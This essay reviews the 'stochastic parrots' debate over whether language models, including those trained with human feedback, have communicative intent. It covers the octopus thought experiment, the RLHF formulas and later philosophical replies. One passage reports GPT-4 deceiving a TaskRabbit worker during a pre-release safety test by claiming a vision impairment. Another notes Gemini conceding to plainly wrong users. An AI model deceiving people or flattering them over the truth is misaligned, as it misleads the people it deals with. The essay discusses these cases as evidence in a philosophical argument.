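# Do chatbots mean what they say? The "stochastic parrots" claim about communicative intent and the reply from models trained on feedback

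## The original claim: no intent behind the text, and meaning supplied by the reader

A language model is a computer system that learns to estimate which words are likely to follow a stretch of text, or which words are missing from it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell" (a pseudonym of Margaret Mitchell), argues that text from such a system has no communicative intent behind it, meaning that nobody is trying to get anything across, and that readers supply whatever meaning they find in it. The paper calls the system a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by probability. It relies on an argument that Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller made in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), that a system that learns only from the outward form of language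 cannot learn meaning.

People now apply the phrase "stochastic parrots" to chatbots of all kinds. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) points out that some of these differ a good deal from the models in the original paper. Today's assistants also learn from human ratings of their answers. Whether the claim applies to them depends on exactly what the original paper claimed and the reasons it gave.

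The systems they had in mind only predicted strings of text. BERT, a Google model from 2019, had 340 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 570 gigabytes. These models were setting records on tests of language understanding, and researchers had begun to write that the models "understand" sentences. Bender and Koller thought this was hype. They cited Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao, who took a test of argument comprehension on which BERT did surprisingly well and added copies of the items with one piece negated, so that single words no longer gave the answer away. BERT's score fell to chance. The 2021 paper also warned about energy use, web-scraped training data too large for anyone to document, and the harm that follows when readers take fluent output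 for somebody's words. Its draft led to Gebru's exit from Google, according to headlines on the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots* page.

### Form, standing meaning and intent

Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, pixels or bytes, or movements of the mouth or hands. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve by using a form, such as telling someone something, getting them to do something, or being sociable. Meaning is the relation between the two. If E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents, meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which the expression e can be used to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

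The link between expressions and intents depends largely on a second relation, which Bender and Koller write as C ⊆ E × S. It pairs a language's expressions with their standing meanings, which stay the same whoever uses them and wherever. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, borrow an example from Wittgenstein to show how the two relations differ. A builder shouts "Slab!" at his coworkers. The word's standing meaning is just a slab, but he intends for somebody to bring him one.

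A speaker starts with an intent and picks an expression whose standing meaning suits it in the circumstances. The listener works out the standing meaning from the language, then guesses the intent from the situation and their beliefs about the speaker's state of mind. The intent can be far from the standing meaning. Someone advised never to ask "two China trips" to the same party, for example, has to work out that a China trip is a person who has just come back from China. Intents and standing meanings both tie language to things outside it, since intents are about things like windows and bank accounts, and standing meanings must be checkable against a model of the world. Bender and Koller claim that a learner who gets only form can learn neither how expressions relate to intents (M) nor how they relate to standing meanings (C).

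The idea of starting from what a speaker intends goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who asked for rather more than a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice* (2005) explains his account with a driver who flashes her headlights at you at night. She means that your lights are off if three things hold:

1. She intends you to believe that your lights are off.
2. She intends you to recognise that intention.
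3. She intends your recognising it to be part of your reason for believing it.

Grice's *Meaning* (1957) motivates the third condition with two cases. If I show Mr. X a photograph of his wife with another man, it convinces him whatever he thinks I intend, and it would do so even if I had left it in his room by accident. If I draw the same scene, the drawing convinces him only if he thinks I am trying to inform him and not just doodling. Grice counted only the drawing as a case of meaning something. He did not think the conditions required a conscious plan before every remark.

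Bender and Koller adopt Grice's distinction between standing meaning and what a speaker means, but they define intent as a purpose one pursues by speaking, which leaves out his second and third conditions. A system could conceivably meet their looser standard while failing Grice's stricter one.

### The octopus, the Java program and the missing half of the data

Bender and Koller make their main argument through a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by undersea telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see either island, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he predicts B's replies with great accuracy. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable, and starts answering A as if he were B.

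At first this works, because A and B mostly exchanged small talk about their days. Small talk has a social function, so a reply only has to fit what came before. The scene is meant as a large concession to the critics that a system with nothing except form can be a passable chatbot.

Next A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks what B thinks. O has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but he has noticed that these words appear in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", and that B used to answer messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!" So he sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she knows what the words mean in English, assumes that whoever typed them had a reason to, and supplies the rest of the meaning herself.

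Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Nothing B ever wrote fits the situation, and O cannot connect her words to the sticks and the bear. Bender and Koller say O would give himself away here, if A survived long enough to notice. They tried the scene on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and its output included the advice to "punch the bear, and then run faster to the store".

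Bender and Koller acknowledge that the bear scene tests two abilities, since A needs someone who can connect words to things and who can also reason and improvise. An octopus who fails might lack either. Their GPT-2 trials have the same problem. Given the prompt "Three plus five equals", the model produced seven, six, ten and five, and they judged the sum to be beyond any pure language model. Today's systems add three and five without difficulty. This shows how little one can infer from a particular model's failures, though it doesn't refute the claim outright, because most of these systems have been trained on more than string prediction.

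The Java example is cleaner because the gap between standing meaning and intent hardly matters in a programming language, where a program's meaning is simply the function from its inputs to its outputs. In the example, a hypothetical language model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, the site where programmers share their work, but sees no compiler, sample inputs or outputs. It is then asked to run a program. Bender and Koller add a version in English, in which a system gets a mass of text and a separate mass of unlabelled photographs, and must then say how many dogs in a given picture are jumping. They call both tests ridiculous and unfair because the training data never connects the code or text to its meaning.

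Bender and Koller argue that more text would not help, since the octopus can already listen for as long as he likes. People keep coming up with new things to say, so he would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This seems to me the weakest step in the paper, because it treats rote memory as the only alternative to learning meaning, and their own octopus does something in between when he generalises from mangos to coconuts. They also argue that children do not pick up a language from broadcasts alone, citing Dutch children who chose to watch German television but did not learn German from it. That is decent evidence about how people learn, but much weaker evidence about what a machine of a different design could extract from far more text.

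Cheng and Cotterell have since put the octopus argument into a form that does not depend on any story. They ask how well a listener who sees only the words can recover what the speaker intended, and split the listener's remaining uncertainty in two:

H(intent | words) = H(intent | words, context) + I(intent; context | words)

H stands for uncertainty, and I for the information that one thing carries about another. The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the whole situation. Cheng and Cotterell assume it is small because people mostly understand each other. The second term is the ambiguity that only the context could settle, and no representation of the words can resolve it, however much text went into producing that representation. This limits how often anyone can get the intent right from words alone, which is a weaker result than "no way to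 learn meaning". The limit is low for "Slab!" and high for a sentence that spells everything out, and it applies equally to a machine and to a person who finds a stray note.

### The 2021 passage

The best-known passage of the 2021 paper is about whether a system intends anything by its own text, not whether it can work out what other people intend. Bender and colleagues write that text from a language model is "not grounded in communicative intent", or in a model of the world or of what is in the reader's mind. These are three separate denials, so evidence against one need not count against the others. For example, a weather program that turns readings into sentences has some model of the world but no model of its readers.

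"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives two reasons for its claim that a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it. The first is that "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". This is best read as a claim about the model's own position, since the data consisted largely of people sharing thoughts with listeners. The model only saw their messages afterwards, like the octopus, and never had anyone to address. The second reason is that the machine lacks the ability to share thoughts.

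The first reason describes how developers trained these systems, and developers can change that. The second would apply however the systems were trained, but Bender and colleagues assert it in half a sentence and offer no separate argument for it. Even the first reason supports its conclusion only if a system cannot acquire an ability that its training never exercised. Bender and Koller had argued for something like this assumption about the meaning relation, but nobody had done so about models of the world or of readers.

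The rest of the passage explains why the text still seems intended. Older models predicted each word from roughly the previous five, and their text soon became incoherent. GPT-3 could produce paragraphs that seemed coherent. When two extremism researchers prompted it with a question about a Russian mercenary group, it returned a series of questions and answers, including a career history of the group's leader. Bender and colleagues argue that the reader supplies this coherence. People in conversation understand each other by working out what the other person believes and wants, using background that both know they share. They do the same with writers they have never met, building a partial picture of the person. When there was no writer, readers still imagine one and connect the sentences into that person's train of thought, so coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". Attributing intent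 in this way can cause harm. After a translation program rendered a Palestinian man's "good morning" on Facebook as "attack them" in Hebrew, Israeli police took the program's words for his intent and arrested him.

This is a persuasive explanation of why people would see intent in a text that had none. It can't show that the text had none, because readers interpret a letter from a friend in exactly the same way. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, worry that this reasoning, taken far enough, leads to the conclusion that readers supply all meaning, even in human speech. The argument that intent is absent has to rest on the two reasons.

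Stone and Stojnić also ask what the illusion is an illusion of. Suppose a doctor means to text her child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", but sends it to a nurse by mistake, and the nurse carries out a test at four. The nurse was wrong to think the doctor meant the message for a nurse, but it would be bizarre to say that the sentence had no meaning. The 2020 paper respects this distinction. When A reads the octopus's messages, she relies on the standard English meaning of his words, and her mistake is about what he is trying to tell her. In 2021 Bender and colleagues write less carefully that people find meaning "where there is none", which sounds as if the sentences themselves were empty. Their argument needs only the narrower claim that the words have their usual meaning but nobody means anything by them.

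### Having an intent and recognising one

The octopus does have intents. He is lonely, wants company, and sets out to make A believe that he is B. But he doesn't understand what A intends or what his own words convey to her. The story therefore supports a claim about recognising intents, and Bender and Koller conclude that form alone gives a learner too little to connect expressions with the intent "of human language users". The 2021 paper makes the further claim, without a second thought experiment, that a language model has no intents of its own.

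Intending to communicate something depends on understanding meaning. A speaker who has no idea what "rope" refers to can hardly intend to tell someone about rope, so a system that had learned nothing of meaning could not intend to convey anything in particular by its sentences. But understanding meaning does not imply an intent to communicate. If a model turned out to be very good at working out what its users want, that would count against the 2020 argument but leave open whether the model wants to tell them anything. The two abilities need separate evidence, and much of the later debate conflates them.

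### The limits the authors set

Bender and Koller explicitly limited their argument to systems trained on form alone. They allowed that a system could conceivably learn meaning from data that include something beyond form, to the extent that the data represent the intent. Their examples included reading-comprehension sets and sentence pairs with labels such as "entailed", which state relations of meaning, and photographs alongside text, which give words something to refer to. They also cited dialogue records with notes on whether the exchange succeeded, including signs of stress or where the listener was looking, because these help indicate when a form achieved its purpose. They called this line of research exciting.

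They made a similar concession about Java. Real code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that state what output a piece of code should give for a given input, and a learner could conceivably pick up what Java means from these. They added that developers would first have to equip the learner to identify and interpret the tests. It isn't obvious why this would be necessary, since a unit test is just more text to a system that predicts strings, and predicting it well means predicting outputs from inputs. If that counts as partial grounding, then ordinary training text was never quite as free of grounding as the thought experiments required.

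Footnote 22 of the 2021 paper distinguishes communicative intent from what it calls controlled generation, in which a larger system steers a language model towards a certain style or topic. The works it cites include a generator of sensational headlines tuned by reinforcement learning (training by reward) and XiaoIce, a chatbot designed to be empathetic. So when its authors drew this distinction, they already knew of systems whose developers had gone beyond plain prediction.

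To tell the two apart, they propose asking whether the system, "or the organization deploying the system", has accountability for the truth of what comes out. This gives strange results as a test for intent in Grice's sense. Someone who slips an anonymous note under a door means something by it, though nobody can hold them to it. If a company accepted legal liability for its chatbot's statements, the chatbot would pass the test without having changed. Accountability is about whether a misled reader has anyone to go back to. That was a central worry of the 2021 paper, which warned of large amounts of fluent text entering conversations with no person or institution answerable for it.

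## The case that training on feedback gives models something like intent

Bender and colleagues argued that a language model's text has no intent behind it because the model's training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener and because the model lacks the ability to do so. Developers have since added stages of training in which people or programs judge what a model writes. Critics argue that this feedback weakens the case against intent. Some dispute the reason about training and others the reason about ability, but a few of their arguments would apply equally to a model that had never received feedback.

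### Learning from people's ratings

Developers still begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the result "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". It continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions. To turn it into an assistant, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

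People first write example answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Next the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and raters rank them. The later training needs far more ratings than people could supply, so developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers to prompts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says developers usually build one by converting a language model to output a single number instead of words.

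The scores rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(first answer preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. If the first answer scores 2.0 and the second 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and the chance that a rater prefers the first is about 82%. The reward model learns by making this loss as small as possible across all the comparisons:

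loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The loss is about 0.20 if the rater chose the first answer and about 1.70 if the rater chose the second, in which case training changes the scores much more. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the loss. The scores only record how raters compare answers, so one false answer can still score much higher than another.

Finally the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. With nothing to hold it back, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the algorithm tries to maximise the average of

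r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability that the earlier model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. *RLBFF* (2025), which aims to combine human feedback with rewards a program can verify, found that a β of 0.01 worked best in its experiments. At that value, an answer loses about 0.05 points if training has made it a hundred times more likely.

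Training on feedback had a large effect on GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

RLHF gives a model readers who react to what it writes, which the octopus lacked while learning. The argument about training therefore no longer describes these systems accurately. But the raters are more judges than listeners, since an answer is rewarded if a rater likes it, whether or not the rater learned anything from it or believed it. By the final step, the scores come mostly from a program that imitates a rater. Footnote 22 of the 2021 paper had already distinguished reward-tuned generators from systems with communicative intent.

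### Learning from results

For some tasks, a program can check the model's answers. Developers give the model a programming problem, run the code it writes against unit tests, and reward it if the tests pass. They can do the same in mathematics with a proof checker. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces whatever tended to come before a reward, including any intermediate steps it wrote. Millière and Buckner note that the most advanced models go through a special training stage that teaches them to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. SE Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, lists the signals now in use: code execution, unit tests, automated theorem provers, multiple-choice exams and people's evaluations.

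An agent runs a model in a loop. Software reads the model's output, carries out any command in it, such as a search or a test run, and adds the result to the model's input so that the model can continue from there. A coding agent can run the tests, find that one fails, edit a file and run them again. If developers reward only the finished task, they indirectly reward any intermediate step that helps to finish it, which can include a message to a person.

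Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts that models trained on feedback still predict the next word but denies that this settles much. Each call to the model yields probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), but RLHF has changed the parameters that produce those probabilities, and a model in a loop with tools can use the same mechanism to select actions and respond to their results. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from a model's pretraining objective that it only predicts tokens. It is also doubtful that "prediction" is still the right word after reinforcement learning, since the probabilities no longer estimate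 what a writer would have put next but reflect what earned a reward.

This rules out one way of arguing from a model's training to its lack of intent, which is to assume that a system can only ever do what pretraining taught it. Lin still denies that these systems have unified beliefs or intentions. Some feedback, such as the result of a unit test, also involves no listener. A model that learned only from a proof checker might become very good at pursuing a result without ever having addressed anyone.

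### Grounding and the scope of the 2020 argument

Gyges builds on the 2020 paper's concessions about photographs and unit tests, pointing out that developers have trained every major model since GPT-4 on more than text, and that the rewards described above connect words and code to their consequences on a far larger scale than in the Java example. These models have partial grounding by Bender and Koller's own criterion. If the argument covers only systems trained to predict strings, it doesn't apply to the leading models. Defenders who extend it to current assistants go beyond its premises, which Gyges compares to proving that telegraphs cannot carry video and then concluding that televisions are impossible.

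Gyges is right about the scope. Gyges also objects that the argument was out of date on publication, because image-captioning systems had existed since 2015. This objection is weaker than it sounds, since Bender and Koller had excluded such systems from their argument. Gyges goes too far in adding that the 2020 argument, taken literally, implies that current models do have meaning. Bender and Koller said only that a system could "conceivably" learn meaning from richer data. The grounding is also likely to be patchy. Passing tests connects Java to what Java programs do, and photographs connect "dog" to how dogs look, but neither does much to ground a word like "promise".

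Mollo and Millière, whose work Millière and Buckner summarise, give a more careful version of the argument. It concerns what gives an internal state the function of representing something in the world. Suppose a state in a frog's brain usually responds to flies but occasionally to a bee. The response to the bee is a mistake only if the state is supposed to detect flies, and many philosophers would say that it acquired this function through a history of selection. Pretraining selects a model's internal states for their help in predicting words, a function entirely within language. Mollo and Millière argue that training on human preferences selects them partly for producing factually accurate answers, and so gives them a function that involves the world. On this view, a model could have grounded states without ever processing an image, and training on images might not be enough to produce them.

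This explains how a rating alone could connect words to things, which Gyges mostly takes for granted. But it depends heavily on the raters, because if they cannot tell a true answer from a convincing false one, they select for convincing answers whether or not they are true.

Connecting words to things would not be enough to make the model a speaker, even if it succeeded completely. A program that labels photographs connects "dog" to dogs without trying to tell anyone anything. A system has to grasp what its words mean before it can intend anything by them, so Gyges removes an obstacle to intent but doesn't show that the model has it. The essay targets the argument about training, and it does show that the training has changed. But most of the signals it lists put the model in contact with things, and only the human evaluations come close to the contact with a listener that Bender and colleagues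 found missing.

### The intentions of imagined authors

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts from the fact that people wrote most of the training text for a purpose. A writer's beliefs and desires affect what comes next in a text, so inferring them helps a model predict it. Andreas claims that models, while predicting text, sometimes infer partial representations of the likely writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then influence the model's output in the way that a speaker's intentions influence speech.

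He illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both, contradictions included. Andreas generated 10,000 short articles, each by a single author, and trained a small language model on them without any information about who wrote what. A simple classifier could then identify the type of author from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set the internal state to the average for the first type of author, the model produced that author's statements 89% of the time.

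Andreas finds the same pattern in models of real text. Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without giving it the star ratings, and found a single unit that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. They could make the model write praise or complaints by fixing that unit at a high or low value. In another experiment, researchers asked models questions whose most common answer online is wrong. About 38% of the answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed them to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories.

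Changing the representation changes what the model writes, so these experiments show more than that a model can recognise an intent. They are good evidence against the training argument's assumption that a model which saw only other people's messages could learn nothing about how intents produce sentences. But they are weak evidence that models have intents of their own, as Andreas says. He asks whether the encyclopedia model as a whole is an agent with communicative intent and answers "Clearly not", since it holds no coherent view from one article to the next. Similarly, a novelist writing a liar's speech has the liar's intent in mind and lets it shape every sentence without lying to anyone.

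Pretraining alone produces these representations, but feedback could matter at the next step. Andreas observes that pretraining yields a model of a population of agents, whereas an assistant has to be one particular agent, and he suggests that later, interactive training could build on what pretraining supplies. RLHF looks like a crude way of doing this, since it rewards the answers of one sort of author (helpful, polite, reasonably well informed) at the expense of all the others. His experiments could not settle whether the favoured author's intentions become the model's own or the model merely imitates that author far more often.

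Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, are more willing to speak of the model's own intent, and they distinguish two senses of it. They say models have intent in the semantic sense, which means that their words come from an internal representation of what the words are to mean. They hold that a word's meaning comes largely from how its concept relates to other concepts. "Postage stamp", for example, gets its meaning from its links to payment, letters and delivery, and would keep that meaning if stamps were made of glass or tracked entirely online. Models learn many such relations from text, and their sentences express them.

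In the pragmatic sense, a system has intent if it plans what to achieve with a sentence. Piantadosi and Hill are more cautious about this kind of intent. They think it "probable" that large models plan implicitly, representing the situation and weighing the likely consequences of what they might write, but less explicitly and less well than people do.

The 2021 claim is about intent in the pragmatic sense. A weather program that turns readings into sentences has something like semantic intent, but it isn't trying to tell anyone about the rain. Piantadosi and Hill are sure only that models have semantic intent, which doesn't answer the 2021 argument that models lack the ability for pragmatic intent. They think models probably have pragmatic intent too, which would refute that argument. They cite work showing that models keep track of situations through a text, but this falls short of showing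 that models weigh how a sentence will affect a reader. They also attribute part of the gap between models and people to what each is trained to do. That part may have narrowed, because RLHF rewards whole answers according to how a reader responds to them.

### GPT-4's excuse, and who set the goal

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) begin with reasons to doubt that models have communicative intentions. A person's communicative intentions are fairly definite, last for some time, and fit with the person's other plans and beliefs. If a model ends a paragraph about a retiring chief executive with "She left the company in a strong position", the sentence could mean that either the company or the executive was in a strong position. A human author would normally have meant one or the other, but there may be no fact about which the model meant. A model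 that gives facts about birds when prompted to answer as a bird scientist may also deny that birds exist when prompted to answer as a conspiracy theorist.

They then describe a case that points the other way. In a safety test before the release of GPT-4, testers gave the model access to TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs. The model asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and the worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. The testers had prompted the model to write down its reasoning, and it wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and that it should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

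Millière and Buckner see a limited analogue of communicative intent in this case. The model took several steps towards a result, one of which was trying to make a person believe something false. They add that a human supplied the goal of getting the CAPTCHA solved, that this goal wholly determined the "intention" in context, and that the case is an anecdote about a system outsiders could not examine.

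The fact that a human set the goal is a weak objection. A receptionist who falsely says the boss is in a meeting, because the boss wants no visitors, still intends to deceive the caller. On Millière and Buckner's account, the model added the excuse itself. The excuse also fitted the worker's suspicion, which counts against the 2021 passage's separate claim that a model's text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind. A bigger problem is that the evidence is anecdotal. A model trained on many stories about robots in disguise might produce both the reasoning and the excuse as the likeliest continuation, and one transcript cannot rule this out. The case challenges the argument about ability and makes a flat denial harder to defend, but does not refute it.

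According to Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey, the philosopher Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help it reach a goal over several steps. Many systems trained on feedback arguably qualify. To have desires, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most agents built on language models don't meet this standard because their designers specify their goals. If Butlin is right, a model could say something to get a result without wanting it the way a person would.

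Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, also grants that feedback training arguably gives chatbots implicit goals, but doubts that this makes them speakers. He asked the 2024 versions of two chatbots to multiply large numbers and then disputed their answers. Google's Gemini always conceded, even when the user was plainly wrong, and GPT-4o offered to recompute every time. Piwek thought a speaker who cares about what they have said would behave nothing like this. But constant concession is roughly what one would expect from a system trained to win approval, so Gemini may have had a goal other than getting the answer right.

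### Whether people meet Grice's conditions

The philosopher Nuhu Osman Attah argues that the case against intent in language models relies on strong Gricean assumptions about what speakers do, and that evidence about human speech has made those assumptions untenable. In his view, without them there is no good reason to think that models lack communicative intentions. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, cites Attah's 2025 paper in a discussion of early child language. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" is communicating, but she hardly intends her father to recognise her intention and to act partly because he has recognised it. Leighton also mentions small talk, which often isn't meant to produce any particular belief, and the set words of priests and judges, which get their force from the institution regardless of what the speaker privately intends.

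These examples show that Grice's full conditions are too strict as a test of who can use language. Anyone who denied that models can communicate because they fail those conditions would have to deny it of toddlers too. But Bender and Koller asked only for a purpose behind the words, and the two-year-old easily meets that standard because she wants the cookie. So Attah's argument works against the claim that models lack the ability to communicate when that claim rests on Grice's full conditions, but it does little against the version in the 2020 and 2021 papers.

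Perez Leon (2024), in *Do Language Models Communicate?*, goes further and argues that communication does not require intent, since intent is so often absent or unreliable. That would allow models to communicate, but it gives up the claim that they intend anything. Leighton similarly thinks that models take part in language without having communicative intentions, and points out that the intentions in an exchange often belong to somebody else. When a tenant asks a model to draft an email to a landlord, the tenant has something to tell the landlord.

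## Answers from Bender and from philosophers who also deny intent

Bender does not deny intent to every machine. In a 2024 lecture, *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, she asked whether each of a series of artefacts has communicative intent and, separately, whether it can recognise anyone else's.

| | Intent it has | Intent it recognises |
|---|---|---|
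| A sign reading "Dogs must be carried" | None; it represents the intent of some person or group | None |
| A calculator | Probably just its makers' intent to provide accurate answers | Limited: the user wants to know what an expression comes to |
| A flight-booking dialogue system | To get the details its database needs, and to report the flights that match | Limited to the actions it can take |
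| ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 | Perhaps to produce engaging text on the topic | Not discussed |
| ChatGPT | Not discussed at this point | None |

The booking system is the kind of program researchers were building around 1990. It has slots for details such as cities and dates, and asks questions until they are full. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into follow-up questions. Bender calls ELIZA's intent tenuous and too far removed from the standing meaning of its text. If ELIZA asks about your family, any purpose behind the question is to keep you typing, not to learn about them.

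Later in the lecture, she returns to systems like ChatGPT when she discusses "untethered" generation, where nobody controls the specific content. Her examples include a GPT-3 bot that posted on Reddit and a New York City chatbot that gave false answers to legal questions. She suggests that if such machines have any intent, it is engagement without commitment to content, or simply a plausible continuation.

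This position is softer than the flat denial of 2021, and it fits RLHF fairly well. A model trained to win raters' approval could have the goal of engaging people without trying to tell them what its sentences mean. To refute her, critics would have to show that a chatbot also has goals about the content of what it writes.

### A booking agent built on a language model

If an airline replaces its old booking program with an agent that runs on a language model, does the agent belong with the booking system on Bender's list, or with ChatGPT?

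The case for comparing the agent to the booking system is that they have the same job. The agent has to pass a departure city, a destination and a date to the airline's software, and if the customer hasn't mentioned a date, it asks for one. The question's purpose matches its standing meaning, which was not true of ELIZA's questions. The agent may also handle a customer who needs to be at her sister's in Leeds by Friday lunchtime. Bender objects that a system that recognises only pre-programmed intents cannot take full part in a conversation, but nobody programmed this customer's intent in advance.

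Engineers can write the old program so that "Your flight is booked" appears only when the database contains a booking. Stone and Stojnić argue that the text of such systems gets its meaning from designers, who made sure it would faithfully render the data. A chatbot's designers have made no such decisions about its sentences. Nobody has tied the ChatGPT agent's sentences to the bookings, so it could announce a booking after the airline's software had returned an error, or without having contacted the software at all.

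That is a good reason to trust the old program more, but not to credit it with more intent. If the old program's intents come from its designers' work, they are the designers' intents, and the program is in the same category as the calculator. If they come from what it does with customers' answers, the new agent does the same things and more. Bender doesn't specify in her slides which she means, but on either reading it is hard to see how the old program could have more intent than the new one. Still, this argument supports only the narrow intents that the booking requires, not any intent behind what the agent writes about Leeds.

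### The 2026 post, and whether people are parrots too

In a May 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender writes that the phrase "stochastic parrots" is a description, not an argument or a hypothesis, and that the argument is in her 2020 paper with Koller. The phrase is a description, but the passage in the 2021 paper where it appeared also gave reasons for denying intent, one about the model's training and one about its abilities, and critics are entitled to test them.

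Referring readers back to the 2020 paper also has a drawback, because that paper supports the denial of intent only indirectly, through its claim that form alone cannot teach meaning. Bender also allows in the post that models trained on images and text may meet the paper's definition of understanding in an extremely thin way. For those models, the indirect argument supports at most the conclusion that their intents would be thin too, rather than a flat denial of intent.

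Her remaining point is that later training steps and system prompts (standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's text) shape a remix of the training data. This bears directly on RLHF, which she never mentions in the slides of her 2024 and 2026 lectures. The description has some force, because feedback works on a model that got its fluency from other people's writing. But where the material came from doesn't settle whether anyone means anything by it. A ransom note made of words cut from newspapers is a remix, and the kidnapper means every word. Bender needs the further claim that nothing in the system means anything by the words, as the kidnapper does, and she assumes this rather than showing it when she calls the output a remix.

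Bender says that people often tell her on Twitter and by email that humans are stochastic parrots too, or ask, "Isn't that just what people do?" She calls this retort inherently dehumanizing. She argues that the people who ask are surely aware of their own agency when they speak, so the question casts doubt only on hers, and therefore on her full humanity.

Bender develops the point in a 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*. She defines dehumanization to include failing to perceive someone as fully human and acting in ways that express that failure. She quotes Alexis Baria and Keith Cross, who say that comparing brains with computers understates the mind's complexity and overstates the computer's wisdom.

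This is a decent answer to somebody who doubts that other people mean what they say. We each know from our own case that speakers can have intents, and we have good reason to think other people have them too. It doesn't answer someone who accepts all that and asks how people differ from machines. A person can think that a chatbot has a small degree of intent without thinking less of Bender. Her more substantial answer is that communication is a joint activity, in which people work out together what they mean, and that nobody designs machines to take part in it. The same lecture discusses human feedback only as hidden labour, citing OpenAI's statement that 260 physicians had annotated 600,000 outputs for ChatGPT Health.

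### Whether fine-tuning changes what the model is doing

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback. Shanahan compares two answers to the question of which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob, who is human, knows that Alice asked, that she will hear his reply and that it will affect what she believes. He intends to give her a fact she wants. Shanahan says that BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model, has no communicative intent because it doesn't know there is a person at the other end.

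Shanahan thinks that fine-tuning (further training after pretraining) changes little. For example, if half the public adored a politician named Boris Frump and the other half loathed him, the original model might be equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an obscenity. After RLHF, it might produce "a well-known politician". In Shanahan's view, the user of the original model is really asking which words are likely to come next, and the user of the trained model is asking the same question about words that raters would approve of. He therefore still considers the trained model a model of how words are distributed in human language, only "slightly skewed".

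The mathematics of RLHF partly supports him. If training reached the exact optimum of the formula given earlier, with its reward r and its penalty β for moving away from the earlier model, the new probabilities would be

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) just makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the trained model is indeed a reweighted version of the earlier one. But the skew need not be slight. With β at 0.01, an answer that scores 0.1 points more than another gains on it by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, but the example shows that "skewed" covers everything from a nudge to a near-total replacement of what the model would have written.

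A probability distribution could describe Bob's replies too, and years of feedback from Alice have presumably skewed it. Such a description doesn't show whether intents produce the replies. Shanahan's best reason for denying intent to BOT is that it knows nothing about the person it is answering. This is a claim about a particular system's abilities, and evidence could overturn it.

He also imagines training a model from scratch by RLHF, with an astronomical number of raters rewarding random strings that happen to contain a meaningful fragment. Given enough time, the model would end up much like one trained on text. He concludes that what the finished model is like matters more than how it was made. This counts equally against critics who think a history of feedback is enough to produce intent and against the 2021 paper's argument that a model lacks intent because its training never involved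 a listener.

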